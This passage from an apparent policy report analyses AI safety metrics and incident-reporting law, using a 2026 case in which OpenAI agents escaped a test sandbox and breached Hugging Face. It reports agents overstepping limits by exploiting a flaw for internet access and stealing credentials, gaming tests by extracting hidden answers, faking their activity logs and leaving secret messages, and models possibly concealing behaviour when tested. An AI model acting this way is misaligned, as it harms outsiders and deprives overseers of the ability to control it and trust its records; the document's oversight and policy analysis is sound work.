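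Suppose the developer ran 50,000 sessions in a quarter and monitored 46,000 of them. Coverage is 92%, which looks respectable. These invented figures look much worse after separating the sessions in which the agent had live access to the internet:

| Sessions | Total | Monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With live internet access | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Without | 45,000 | 44,000 | 97.8% |
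| All | 50,000 | 46,000 | 92% |

Internet-connected sessions are a tenth of the total but three-quarters of the unmonitored ones, and an agent could most easily harm outsiders in them. If the developer published only total coverage, it could raise that figure to 94% by monitoring the remaining 1,000 offline sessions, which may be the easiest to reach. Coverage of internet-connected sessions would still be 40%. The metric therefore has to include coverage for each category, and the threshold for action has to apply to each category separately.

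Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's monitoring covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the July incident. The figure for coding agents did not measure coverage of those evaluations. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it had improved the monitor with the benefit of hindsight.

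The incident also shows a weakness in the invented breakdown. OpenAI had not given those agents internet access. They got it by exploiting a flaw in an internal service, so a table based on intended permissions would have listed their sessions as offline. A breakdown by type of work (training, evaluation or staff use) and by the model's capability would have been harder to get wrong.

A company can also narrow the denominator by choosing which rule to measure compliance against. OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time of the incident. The requirement extends to ordinary use with tools only for its newer Astra-class models. OpenAI could comply fully with this requirement and still fall short of its broader goal, so if it published a figure of 100%, it would need to state whether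 the figure refers to the requirement or the goal.

A response-time metric also needs a clear starting point. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes "after concerning activity is surfaced". The 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts, so OpenAI could meet the target even if the monitor ran a day late. The invented definition therefore requires monitoring within an hour.

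Coverage also doesn't measure how many unauthorised actions the monitor misses in the sessions it reads. If a monitor reads 92% of sessions but recognises only 60% of the unauthorised actions in them, it catches about 55% of all such actions (0.92 × 0.6), assuming they are equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions. A developer can estimate the 60% by staging unauthorised actions and counting how many the monitor flags. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, so it may soon have the data for this estimate.

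### Other candidates

Four more metrics draw on records that a well-run developer should already keep.

| Metric | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished before release | Completed evaluations as a share of a list fixed before testing began | The company removes unfinished tests from the list |
| Days to detect | Time from the first unauthorised action until someone with the power to stop it knows | The company starts the clock late or stops it early |
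| Days to fix | Time from detection to a tested repair | The average leaves out faults that are still open |
| Exceptions granted | Waivers of a safety rule as a share of the occasions when it applied | Staff break the rule without asking |

A developer that reports the share of evaluations it finished should also list the ones it didn't. A developer that completed 19 out of 20 would report 95%, but the missing test might be the only one on biological weapons. For models that a developer uses only internally, the deadline for finishing evaluations should be the start of internal use.

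OpenAI's account of the July incident shows how much days to detect depends on which events start and end the count. An agent first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July, 54 days later. Counting from 11 July, when agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers, gives 8 days. An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden internet access in late May, and treating that as detection would reduce the figure to a few days. The leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing. Under the definition in the table, the May observation would count as detection only if the team that made it had the power to stop the runs.

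A metric for days to fix can hide unrepaired faults if it averages only completed repairs. Suppose a company repaired eight faults in five days each and has left two others open for 100 days. The average for completed repairs is five days. Including the two open faults at their current age raises it to 24 days, and it will keep rising until the company fixes them. Publishing the number and age of open faults alongside the average would reveal the backlog.

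A low number of exceptions may mean either that managers are strict or that staff have stopped asking for them. An auditor could check by comparing the register of exceptions with a sample of decisions.

### How the counting rule decides the result

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One had invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

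The rate is 8.2% if the unit is a run with at least one such action (10 ÷ 122), or 15.6 per 100 runs if the unit is an action (19 ÷ 122). The share of runs is better for judging how often an agent misbehaves, while the number of actions gives some idea of the extent of the misbehavior when it occurs. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so a company reporting the same events might truthfully count one incident.

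The rate also varied by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. AISI could have raised the overall rate by testing Mythos 5 more often. None of these rates describes ordinary use, because AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the task appear to have no permitted solution.

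Test conditions can affect a result more than the model does. In an OpenAI evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that accompany ChatGPT. A developer that published only the lower figure would describe its product accurately but reveal little about its research environment, where the July incident took place.

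Scoring rules can move a capability measure just as far. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, depending on what it did with those attempts:

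| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under either alternative. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model could do honestly, since nobody knows whether it would have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting it as success rewards a skill the test was not designed to measure. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval for that method is so wide.

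METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A regulator should fix the scoring rule in advance and also require reports to include the share of attempts that involved cheating, so that readers can see when a headline figure is unreliable.

### Why reported incidents can rise while harm falls

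The number of incidents that a company reports depends on its honesty and its monitoring as well as on its safety:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in a year, detects 30% of them and reports half of those, so the public learns of 3 (20 × 0.3 × 0.5). The next year it has 10 incidents, detects 90% and reports 90% of those, so the public learns of about 8 (10 × 0.9 × 0.9). Reports have almost tripled even though incidents have halved. A regulator that judged the developer by its number of reports would punish it for improving and give its competitors a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

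Estimates of the other two terms make the count much more useful. Staged incidents give an estimate of the share detected, and an auditor can examine a sample of alerts to estimate how many the company should have reported. Dividing the first year's 3 reports by the share detected (0.3) and then by the share of those reported (0.5) recovers the true figure of 20. The result is sensitive to error, since it would be 30 if the share detected were 20% instead of 30%. Staged incidents may also be easier to detect than real ones, because their designers tend to imagine what the monitor already looks for.

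For the first few years, a regulator could treat a rise in reports as neutral unless detection had stayed the same. Serious harm to outsiders is an exception, because victims can report it themselves.

### What a count of zero shows

A developer that finds no incidents in n independent sessions can still have a nonzero incident rate. The upper 95% confidence bound on that rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each session has a probability p of an incident, the chance of n sessions without one is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the bound.

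Finding no incidents in 1,000 test sessions is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. If the model runs two million sessions a year, that rate would produce 6,000 incidents. To support a claim that incidents occur in fewer than one session in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 sessions without an incident. These figures assume that the monitor catches every incident. If it catches only 30%, the bound rises to 3/(0.3 × n), or 1% after 1,000 sessions.

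The rule gives an upper bound of about 7% (3 ÷ 44) for the five models that took no unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, but this treats them as one model. Each had about nine runs, and nine clean runs can't rule out a rate above 25% for any one of them.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent, which is often false for AI agents. If a developer's 1,000 sessions consist of 20 tasks repeated 50 times, and the outcome depends mostly on the task, the effective number of trials is closer to 20 and the bound is closer to 15%. Agents can also influence each other. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, and OpenAI's agents shared their methods on an improvised message board. Once one agent finds a way around a control, many others may follow within days. Developers that report a zero should therefore state the number of distinct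 tasks, the number of sessions and the estimated share of incidents their monitors would catch.

### Gaming, models that recognise tests and help for attackers

A company that publishes a figure has a reason to improve it in the easiest way. It could split one long session into fifty short ones, mark a fault as closed before testing the repair, or relabel an exception as a change of policy. Publishing metrics in pairs, such as the share of agent sessions monitored and the share of agent hours monitored, makes this harder. Definitions should stay fixed for at least a year. A regulator could also choose one extra breakdown after each quarter ends, too late for the company to prepare for it. Penalties should be heavier for a false figure than for a bad one, given the pressure towards lenient measurement that Karnofsky described.

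Models may distort the figures too. A model that recognises a test might behave well until it is over, or hide an ability that would trigger restrictions. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded unauthorised actions could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, an ambiguity that mostly doesn't affect workplace injury figures.

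One remedy is to measure behaviour in real work as well as in tests, and publish both rates. A large gap would suggest that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, although differences in the tasks could also explain the gap. Developers should also report how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested, and whether they train the model on that reasoning. Such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions, and METR credits OpenAI with refraining from it. These remedies have limits. According to METR, ruling out improved evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, so ordinary testing before release cannot do it.

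The remaining objection is that published figures can help attackers. An intruder could learn where to hide from a table showing 40% coverage of internet-connected sessions, and future models might learn the same thing from public text. The regulator should receive the full breakdown immediately. The public could first receive the overall figure and the coverage of the worst category without its name, then the full table once the deadline for closing the gap has passed. Details of how the monitor recognises an attack can stay confidential. A company that monitors 98% of every category reveals very little by publishing its figures, so the case for secrecy about coverage is strongest where coverage is poor, and that secrecy should therefore be temporary.

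### Anthropic's voluntary figures

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It publishes these reports with some redactions and says it aims to have independent outsiders review them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board, has been able to request such a review and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. For the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a private supplement that gave METR evidence ordinary readers did not have, including some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of accelerating AI research.

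The reports contain unflattering information. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During those months, a metric that covered only released products could have shown every filter working. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Neither label has a number attached, so readers can't tell how large the increase was.

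The statements on monitoring have a similar gap. rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog, notes that Anthropic admits its offline monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, does not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters. That would be true whether the monitoring covered 30% of usage or 99%. Anthropic could instead publish the percentage of usage monitored on each cluster, or give the percentages only to a regulator if publishing them would help an intruder.

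The August report, published on the 14th, covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers a month quite a long delay at the current pace of development. The delay is reasonable for quarterly metrics, since someone has to check the figures, but too long for urgent warnings.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which GovAI notes are not hard commitments. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had launched its planned projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Outsiders can easily check whether a project has begun, but its launch doesn't show whether the company's systems have become harder to break into.

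Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to a metric. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models lead. In September 2026 the company put that share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. A percentage reported repeatedly is much easier to follow than a change from "very low" to "low", and this one concerns a development that California wants companies to disclose.

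Anthropic acknowledges using its own models for the ratings. This may be the only practical way to classify so much work, but a model's judgments of who led a task could all be skewed in the same direction, and a large sample would not correct the error. The company also has mixed incentives, because a high figure advertises Claude's abilities but invites calls for regulation. People outside the team could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers, and Anthropic could publish how often their ratings matched the model's. It should also re-rate the earlier months whenever it changes the rating model.

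## Deciding which incidents must be reported

An incident rate means little without a definition of "incident," and that definition also determines which events companies must report to the government. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the state's reporting law did not cover the breach. The drafters of such a law have to decide whether to require reports only after harm occurs, and whether to cover models available only inside the company, deliberate misuse, and near misses.

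### Where to draw the line

Actual harm is the easiest trigger to apply, because a death or costly damage leaves evidence, but reports come only after the harm has happened. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that a law limited to mass harm gives the government little information it wouldn't already have. A trigger based on risk produces earlier reports, but the company has to judge how dangerous an event was, often before it understands what happened. A third option is to list specific events, such as an agent entering an outsider's computer without permission, so that the company needs to establish only that the event took place.

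Developers usually run their most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards, as Arnold and Llerena point out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends covering training, evaluation and internal use. Limiting the duty to released models would spare developers from reporting the results of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and some companies might test less rigorously if every bad result went to a regulator. But a law could cover all three stages and still exempt whatever stays inside a test. For example, it could exempt a model's deception of a simulated supervisor but require a report if a model reached a real company's servers.

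It is harder to decide whether developers should have to report deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, patients suffer the same harm as if the model had acted on its own, and safety frameworks deal largely with this kind of danger. But the police may already be investigating, and the developer may be the last to find out. When an agent acts on its own, the developer often holds the only records, so the case for a duty to report is stronger. Misuse and autonomous action also need different remedies and belong in separate categories. But the duty to report shouldn't depend on knowing the cause. An agent that deletes a customer's files may have misunderstood its task or followed hostile instructions hidden in a web page, and the company may not know which when it discovers the damage.

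The case for requiring reports of near misses comes from older safety systems. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show "what nearly fails repeatedly". Near misses are also more common than accidents, so patterns appear sooner. But a near miss is hard to define, and a company that reports one creates a written record of its weaknesses that a regulator or plaintiff could use. GovAI favours including near misses and protecting companies that report candidly.

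### California's definition and the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were taking an internal test of hacking ability and looking for the answers. About 700 agents took part, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

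California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). The table compares each with the facts of the breach.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No injury, and no known theft of a frontier model's weights | No |
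| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but with limited financial damage and no casualties | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI's agents acted outside its control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Arguable |

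The breach involved both an autonomous cyberattack and models evading their developer's control, which are the kinds of events the catastrophic-risk category covers. But it did too little harm to qualify under Arnold and Llerena's reading, which requires harm on the act's catastrophic scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

Only the deception category can apply without injury or damage, and an incident must meet every part of its definition. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings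 in late August. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks much more like deception than taking a shortcut does.

Readers of the law also disagree about the exemption for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exemption arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the act exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and that behaviour is deceiving the developer.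 KQED's broader reading would let a company exempt almost any misconduct by a model during a test.

The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the breach, with its limited costs, too remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the act covers. Somebody could answer that hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company shows the ability that would make a larger attack possible. The act doesn't set a baseline for the increase, so a developer can reply that it already knew its models could do this and that the risk hasn't changed.

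The state sided with the narrow view. At a hearing of the State Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The finding is defensible given what was public at the time. The evidence about falsified logs, which appeared about two weeks later, weakens it, but the increase in catastrophic risk would still be difficult to prove.

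If the agents had injured one patient by disabling a medical system, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control. If they had caused $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, only the disputed deception category could have applied. If a foreign government copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the weight-theft category until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm.

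The act also treats types of misuse inconsistently. It counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk even if a person directs every step, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion cyberattack that a criminal gang planned with a model could therefore fall outside the definition if the gang approved each action.

Legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident in a late amendment to SB 53, which limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached the act's thresholds when it passed.

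### Whether the vetoed bill would have covered the breach

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, a way to shut models down, and incident reports on different terms from SB 53's. Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", and pointed to "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

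He did not say which of those pathways would have applied to the breach. He was also running for Congress and had an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake. In July, however, he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. His claim is plausible, because legislators softened SB 53 to overcome industry opposition, but it concerns only whether the state would have received a report. Nathan Calvin of Encode goes further, claiming that SB 1047 could have led to compulsory audits and an obligation to prevent such losses of control. That is harder to assess, since nobody knows how companies would have responded or whether an auditor would have noticed the weakness.

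Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's yearly review of definitions does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which legislators can still change. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal standard in place of the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent. Each developer then chooses whether to use the federal standard.

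### The same facts in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require reports of critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena say that both define the term exactly as California does. Both laws are newer than California's, so the comparison matters mostly for future breaches. The shared definition should produce the same doubtful result in all three states, but different officials will interpret it, and New York's new office could read the deception category more broadly than California has. A developer facing that uncertainty might choose to report in all three states.

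The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, summarises the Act's definition as an incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious damage to health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

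This threshold is much lower than California's in some respects. It doesn't require a billion-dollar loss, and property damage can be enough even if no one is injured. But it still requires harm, so a near miss doesn't count. It is also unclear whether the breach qualifies, because Hugging Face is important to AI developers but is not obviously critical infrastructure like a power grid. Damage to its systems might count as serious property damage, and the theft of personal data might involve fundamental rights, depending on what the agents took.

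Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the European Commission but gave no details of the exchange, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their incidents before going public.

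Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said which legal duty was behind the notification, though Article 55 is the obvious candidate. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act, although future incidents may not be. But Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office then demanded more. The notification is therefore evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but only weak evidence that it believed the law required it to.

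The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think this exemption covers the breach, but a Commission official says the Act can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the argument for exemption is also weaker for that model than for the unreleased one. No court has settled the question, and the Commission has so far only requested information.

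Two other cases show how uncertain the European threshold is. Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which probed the site for security flaws. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about this, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about another incident, which the Commission calls "RubyGems", but had filed no formal report. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

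Data-breach laws are not a substitute for reporting by AI developers, because they mostly place duties on the organisation whose data was exposed. Hugging Face therefore had to consider whether to notify its users, whatever OpenAI decided. A victim can describe the damage but can't explain why the agents caused it or say whether they had tried before.

### The federal definition of a control incident

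The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a much broader definition on 16 October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives developers ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because federal agencies must use that term under an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

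The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The event counts whether it occurs in development, evaluation or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

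The Hugging Face breach clearly meets this definition. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but only within the test, and they exceeded that limit by attacking another company. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require deciding whether the agents deceived anyone or how much the risk of catastrophe rose.

The definition also covers conduct that isn't hacking. In one episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer observes that nobody had attacked the model and that this was not a conventional intrusion, yet it resembles the control incident the agencies describe. The episode would fall far short of SB 53's threshold for reporting.

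NIST, the NSA and CISA do not count actions that an adversary directed as the primary cause of a control incident. For example, if a stranger plants instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. This distinction is useful for research because it separates an agent's own conduct from an attack on it. As a reporting rule, it would leave a gap, because a company could withhold a report while it investigated whether an adversary was involved. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is separately looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks of advanced models more generally.

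The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore follow the same practices and classify the same event differently.

Reporting remains voluntary. The agencies ask companies to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, in addition to meeting any legal duties, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The task force said earlier that month that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and has asked an official to design a disclosure process. But CNA had reported in September that no federal law generally requires a company to disclose dangerous behaviour it discovers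 in an AI model.

California could give the federal definition legal force for some developers. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if the document is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the document would then break state law by not complying with it. The federal definition is stricter than California's, but the rest of the document would also have to qualify. Even if it did, few companies would volunteer to report more events than the state requires.

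### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

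That wording would cover the Hugging Face breach. Because it includes the word "could", it would also cover some near misses, such as an agent that obtained a working password for a customer's database and stopped. But it would probably exclude the visa applications, because the model submitted a public form and compromised no confidential information. It would probably also exclude a false tip about a homicide that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside OpenAI would be excluded too unless its conduct threatened an outsider, although such an agent might be the best warning of more serious incidents.

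Part of the change may also be unnecessary, because SB 53 already covers incidents involving internal use, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved such use. The breach fell outside the act mainly because the act requires injury, catastrophe or proof of increased catastrophic risk. Extending the act to more models without changing those conditions would make little difference.

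OpenAI's support still matters because the company opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. A company that has already disclosed its worst known incident also has less to lose from a rule that would make its competitors do the same. OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether legislators could act in time.

A bill in Congress goes further and would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to CNA. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Because it covers attempts, a company would have to report an agent that tried to switch off its monitor and failed. Officials would not get this information under a law that requires reports only when harm occurs. The bill would also need a rule for behaviour during tests, since METR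 found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as quoted by Arnold and Llerena.

The table compares the definitions on the same points.

| Definition | Is harm required? | Unreleased models covered? | Near misses covered? | Would it cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (same definition in New York and Illinois, according to Arnold and Llerena) | Yes, except for deception | Yes | Only some cases of deception | No, according to the state |
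| EU AI Act | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | No | Yes | Yes, as a separate category | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposed wording for California | No | Yes | Some | Yes |

### Whether a low threshold would flood the agency

The main practical objection to a broad definition is that officials would receive more reports than they could read and might miss an important one. This is a real concern under SB 53, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every critical safety incident report that a developer submits. Paperwork would also take up time that companies' engineers could use for repairs.

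One company's search suggests that the most serious incidents would be few enough for officials to read each report carefully. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx. But a broad law would produce many more reports, because it would also cover near misses and events that stayed inside the company.

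The number of reports also depends on how the law groups events. The episode on the German wiki could count as one incident, as 3,103 incidents (one for each agent) or as 14,666 (one for each edit). A sensible rule would combine events that share a cause into one report and require the company to give their number and dates. Otherwise, a company could describe five months of failures as a single incident.

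To handle the volume of reports, Arnold and Llerena propose matching the burden of a report to the severity of the event. The most serious incidents would need a rapid response, while companies could report many others periodically. If a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, a company could send a simple notice first. Only today's narrow categories of incident would require the most demanding disclosures, and a much wider set of events would need only a light report.

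Suppose a developer runs ten million agent sessions in a quarter and its monitors detect 3,000 unauthorised actions. The table shows how those actions would fall into three tiers. All the figures are invented.

| Tier | Event | Number | What the agency receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An agent enters an outsider's system, someone steals model weights, or a person is hurt | 5 | A separate notice for each, then a full report |
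| Routine | An agent defeats a control inside the company, with no outsider affected | 95 | One quarterly list, with a few lines on each |
| Statistical | The company's controls stop the attempt | 2,900 | Totals by type, with the number of sessions monitored |

If five developers of this size reported, the agency would get 25 urgent notices a quarter instead of 15,000 separate reports. It could still see from the totals whether blocked attempts were rising, and ask for details if they were.

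With tiers, the company decides where each event belongs and has a reason to choose the lowest tier. Defining the tiers by facts that others can check makes it harder to misclassify events. If an agent enters an outside system, the system's owner may know and can contradict the company. But nobody outside the company would know that an agent had defeated an internal monitor, so the agency should be able to inspect a random sample of the events in the lower tiers.

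The boundaries would also need revising, because some events will stop being informative once engineers understand them and new ones will appear that no legislator anticipated. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency narrow authority to adjust the reporting categories, and power to investigate when a short form is not enough. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot change the state's definition on its own, so every correction currently needs a new law or a federal standard that the office can adopt.

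## Handling a report from discovery to lessons

After lawmakers define a reportable incident, somebody still has to notice each one, keep the evidence, tell the authorities, find the cause, fix the fault and share the lessons. The current laws deal mostly with telling the authorities, by setting how quickly a developer must report an incident it has already discovered.

### Deadlines for the first report

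California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The EU code of practice sets its deadlines by type of harm and counts them from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

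| Regime | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
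| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is longer for a death than for a cybersecurity breach, possibly because an intruder may still be inside the system, while it can take days to establish that a model contributed to a death. The Commission confirmed OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach four days after the security alert of 19 July, so the company would have met the five-day limit if the breach counted as a serious incident.

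The EU code lets a company send a short first report and add to it later. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The only items California's form must cover are the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

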